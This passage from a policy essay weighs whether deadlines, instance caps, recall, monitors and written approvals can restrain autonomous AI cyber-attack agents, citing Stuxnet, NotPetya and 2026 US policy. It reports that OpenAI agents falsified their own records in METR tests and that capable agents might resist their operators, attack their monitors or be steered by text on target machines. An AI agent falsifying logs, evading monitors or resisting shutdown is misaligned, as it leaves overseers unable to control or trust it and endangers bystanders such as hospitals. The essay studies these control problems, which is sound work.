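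A cap on copying limits how many machines a worm affects, because each copy acts on the machine it is on. The government can limit an agent to one instance of the model, and the agent cannot add a second without finding processors elsewhere, but that one instance can still work on hundreds of machines in turn. If the agent carries its model with it, hardware also limits copying, because many machines lack the memory to run the model. That limit will weaken as small models improve.

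Of these limits, recall benefits most when the government hosts the model itself. The government then only has to stop a program on its own computers, whereas Flame's operators had to get a command to every infected machine. If the tool carries the model with it, the government faces the same difficulty as Stuxnet's operators, who could not reliably reach a tool behind an air gap. It also has to build an agent that survives the depot's attempts to shut it down but still shuts down when its own government orders it to. The Just Security article warns that the systems best at defeating an adversary's defences are also the most likely to be able to resist their own operators.

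A network boundary is weaker in a real operation than in a test. Evaluators own the whole test network and can enclose it, while the government controls only its own end of the connection. It can restrict the agent's traffic to the depot, but once the agent is working from a machine inside, the government cannot control the depot's links to other organisations. NotPetya reached Heritage Valley through a link of this kind.

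The written instruction covers every method, including those the agent has yet to invent, but no mechanism enforces it. Current language models also take in commands and ordinary text as a single stream. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the US Army's cyber institute at West Point, says this leaves the models with no principled way to tell what they should obey from what they should only process. Text on the depot's machines could therefore lead the agent to depart from its orders. Anthropic's tests also suggest that a reminder loses much of its effect within a few turns.

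A government that hosts its agent can therefore rely mainly on the deadline, the cap on instances and recall. These limits control whether the agent runs, but they apply equally whether it is on the depot's server or a hospital's. Stuxnet's limit on effect did the most to protect bystanders, but that kind of limit transfers least well to an AI agent.

### Keeping the limits out of the agent's reach

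The best argument that limits can carry over is that a limit outside the agent does not require anyone to foresee its methods. Stopping the model halts an attack whether the agent invented the technique or used a familiar one. AISI's December test supports this. The agents took over an entire simulated company network with techniques they developed during the test, but they could not reach outsiders because the network had no internet connection.

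The main difficulty is that controls outside the agent often have too little information about what it is doing. A gateway can record that the agent sent a command to the depot, but not whether the command reached the right server or who else relies on that server. A monitor that reads the agent's commands and reasoning has more information, but it may be relying on the agent's own account. For that reason, one of Anthropic's monitors would have made the same mistake as the agent.

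A monitor is more useful if it has information the agent did not supply. For example, the government might hold the depot's purchase records and compare them with a serial number it read directly from the server. As with fingerprints, a second check helps only if it is independent of the first.

Controls outside the agent can therefore limit its running time and its use of anything the government owns. They can control its choice of target only if the government withholds something the attack needs. For sabotage of unusual machinery, that might be the payload, but an attack on an ordinary server may not need anything the government can withhold.

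### Whether adaptation defeats limits set in advance

The opposing view is that nobody can set an agent's limits in advance, because its designers have to decide what to block before they know what it will try. A government would choose the agent for its ability to get past unfamiliar obstacles, and safeguards are obstacles too. The Just Security article makes this point about the most capable agents, which it describes as "designed explicitly to subvert such safeguards".

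An agent that can change its methods can get around a limit that lists forbidden ones. This ability helps it much less against a limit that withholds something it needs, unless it can find a substitute. An agent can't adapt while it isn't running, and it can't work out a decryption key that exists only on another machine. An agent that obtained its own processors could keep running even after a shutdown of the government's computers, but this would take far more skill than finding another way to disable a server.

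Agents are also limited by their current lack of skill, but this limit was not designed and is weakening. Dotterrer and colleagues report that agents often stopped after reaching one objective instead of pursuing further targets. They judged that fully autonomous attacks on sophisticated adversaries would stay out of reach until agents became more consistent. Their evidence included models such as GPT-5.2 Codex, but two later OpenAI models took over AISI's well-defended network in every completed run.

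The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy accepts in its 2026 study of what it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents that technical limits will not be enough. These agents could at least match the work of tens of experienced hackers over several months, with a budget of a million dollars or more. The Just Security article based on the study argues that a ban would probably fail because states want such agents too much. It proposes technical safeguards, backed by rules on who may use an agent and against what.

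Technical proposals include integrity monitoring, which watches for tampering or unexpected behaviour, and fail-safes that shut the agent down. Both have to travel with an agent that is out of contact. One design would put a separate monitoring program on the same machine, with more authority than the agent, and let it stop the agent whenever something looked wrong. This is meant to give a model that travels with the agent a control it cannot alter, as a hosted model already has. But an agent that is good at breaking into machines could also attack the monitor, and the design is still largely untested.

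The researchers want states to promise not to use these agents against nuclear command and control systems, and to affirm that existing norms against attacking civilians and critical infrastructure apply to the agents. They also want senior members of the government to authorise high-risk operations based on a written risk assessment, as they already do for covert action. These rules would keep agents away from the places where disobedience could do the most harm only if states kept their promises, and they would not make the agents more obedient.

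### Whether an agent would spare a hospital

An agent might protect some bystanders better than fixed code can. NotPetya could have spared Heritage Valley's hospitals only if its developers had programmed a check in advance. An agent on the same network would probably have found patient records and a Pennsylvania address, and could have concluded that it was outside Ukraine.

It could also look for the dependencies that Bellovin and colleagues found hard to detect. At the depot, it might read the server's documentation and learn that a civilian clinic orders medicines through the same system. It could then stop and report this dependency, which a serial number check would not reveal.

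Dotterrer and colleagues add that agents may avoid some of the mistakes people make under stress. They cite research indicating that AI can sometimes act in the spirit of the law of armed conflict without a person involved in each decision. One of them co-wrote that research. Acting in the spirit of the law is also a looser standard than complying with it.

Even an agent that can recognise a hospital may not check whether it is in one, or may carry on anyway. Claude Mythos 5 misread evidence during its attack, though copies of it usually recognised the same evidence afterwards. Dotterrer and colleagues also describe agents that pursued minor faults and missed a critical vulnerability nearby. Finding ways into a network is a different task from sparing bystanders, but both require an agent to notice the detail that matters.

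The depot's owners may also try to deceive the agent. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* that AI models are prone to fall for deception and that defenders should build systems to exploit this. A military that expected agents to spare hospitals would have a reason to make its servers look like a hospital's.

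How much an agent's judgement helps depends on what the government lets it decide. Take an invented case in which a fixed check wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 of the wrong machines, and the agent fails to notice that a machine is wrong half the time. Assume that the two errors are independent. If the attack needs approval from both, the share of wrong machines that it hits is:

1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1/2,000

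If approval from either is enough, the share is:

1 − (999/1,000 × 1/2) = 0.5005, or about half

Even an agent with poor judgment halves the number of mistaken attacks if it can only veto attacks that a fixed check has allowed, but letting it overrule a good check makes that check useless. The agent will sometimes veto an attack on the right server. The veto also depends on a check that the agent cannot avoid, which is hard to provide for an ordinary server. Where such a check exists, an agent with a veto could be more selective than Stuxnet was.

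### What an official would be approving

Before approving a fixed tool, an official can ask engineers to run it on a copy of the target and on copies of machines it should leave alone. Under the same conditions, the code should behave the same way in the field. But attackers have long struggled to predict the effects of their operations with confidence, as Sulmeyer notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026). A laboratory copy of the depot, for example, would not include a clinic that nobody knew about, though the tests would still show what the tool itself does.

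Tests of an agent only sample what it might do. Suppose it stays within its authorised scope in 100 test runs out of 100. Its true rate of breaches, p, could still be fairly high. The highest rate that would produce 100 clean runs at least 5 percent of the time is given by:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.03, or 3 percent

At that rate, ten operations would have about a 26 percent chance of at least one breach. That figure holds only if the runs are independent and the agent behaves in the field as it did in the tests. If the developers update the model, the official needs new tests.

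The official is therefore approving a range of actions. The approval can specify the time allowed, the access the agent starts with, the damage it may do and the events that must end the operation. Engineers can test the controls that enforce some of these terms, as they would test fixed code. But the agent chooses its methods within those terms, so the official has to accept methods that nobody has described.

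One way to narrow the range is to have a person approve each step, but that takes time. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative article, OpenAI's agents took 17,600 actions in four days during the Hugging Face attack. If a reviewer spent one minute on each action, the work would take:

17,600 ÷ 60 = 293 hours

That would take more than nine people working eight hours a day for all four days. Maschmeyer concludes that human intervention can prevent errors but gives up the speed that made automation attractive. Reviewing only the important steps takes less work, but someone has to define those steps in advance or trust the agent to recognise them.

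Dotterrer and colleagues write in the West Point agenda that nobody has established when a person should direct the agent, how it should signal that it needs help, or how often people should check its work. If people check too rarely, errors build up unseen. Having the agent explain itself at every step isn't enough, because too much explanation can overload the reader.

The agenda also leaves open who is responsible for what an agent decides. The rules of distinction and proportionality assume that a person is weighing the expected harm, and Dotterrer and colleagues ask how a state can ensure compliance if nobody is. An official could weigh the harm expected from the whole operation before it began, but would have to do so without knowing which methods the agent would choose. The agenda reflects the judgement of four military researchers after three months of discussion, so it is better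 evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of whether the problems can be solved.

### American plans for agents and private operators

The United States may soon have to make decisions of this kind. *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, which the White House published in March 2026, promises to adopt agentic AI in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption" and to give private companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. The strategy does not explain who would approve an agent's operations or what limits would apply.

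Some of the groundwork for state use of AI in cyber operations is in place. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, an article by another member of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight companies in the AI industry, opening the way for it to use their models on classified systems. The article also mentions reports in June that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use its Mythos model for offensive operations, though this secondhand account is thin evidence of how the agency used it.

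On 12 August President Trump signed a memorandum, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It orders a programme in which vetted American companies, under government control, will spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. Two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before a company acts. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. The memorandum gave them 60 days, until 11 October, to write detailed procedures.

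The memorandum does not mention AI, and the Just Security article points out that nothing in it rules out agents. The memorandum does direct the centre that runs the programme to use automation where appropriate, but this appears to concern administration rather than attacks.

Written approval of each operation suits a fixed tool, which the company could submit with its proposal. If the company used an agent, the directors would have to approve the agent's model, its instructions and the barriers around it without a full list of what it might do. They would also depend on the company to notice a breach. The memorandum requires a company to stop and notify the government immediately once it discovers that it has exceeded the approved limits, but AISI took three days to notice what its agents were doing.

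The memorandum's examples of exceeding those limits all concern American people and computers. Its general wording should also cover a foreign hospital, but a company that designed its monitoring around the examples might not check for that case.

An agent could also follow its approval exactly and still hit the wrong kind of target, because no limit on the agent can correct a mistake in the approval itself. Under the memorandum, officials are to assume that a foreign criminal group is neither part of a government nor wholly under a government's direction, unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. If that assumption were wrong, the agent would be attacking another state.

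The Just Security article proposes eight guardrails for agents in the programme. They include tests on realistic simulated networks, certification by senior officials, real-time monitoring, a built-in shutdown mechanism, and tamper-proof logs. The shutdown mechanism and the logs would be reliable only if the agent could not alter them, and METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their own records. Another of the eight would narrow the targets to cases where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk. This is the only one that would protect bystanders even if every control on the agent failed, because the agent would start from fewer places.

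Companies also have a legal reason to care how broadly officials define the approved conduct. In *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, Cooper and Chertoff (2026) write that an agent that bypassed its operational limits would by definition be acting outside government supervision, which could expose the company to significant liability. They cite a recent Supreme Court decision that contractors cannot claim the government's immunity for conduct that the government did not specifically order or authorise.

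A company using an agent would therefore want a broad approval, to cover methods it could not predict. But directors who gave a broader approval would know less about what they were permitting. The memorandum also lets the departments require a bond, which a company would forfeit if it broke its contract. The minimum bond is $1 million, less than half of what NotPetya cost Heritage Valley.
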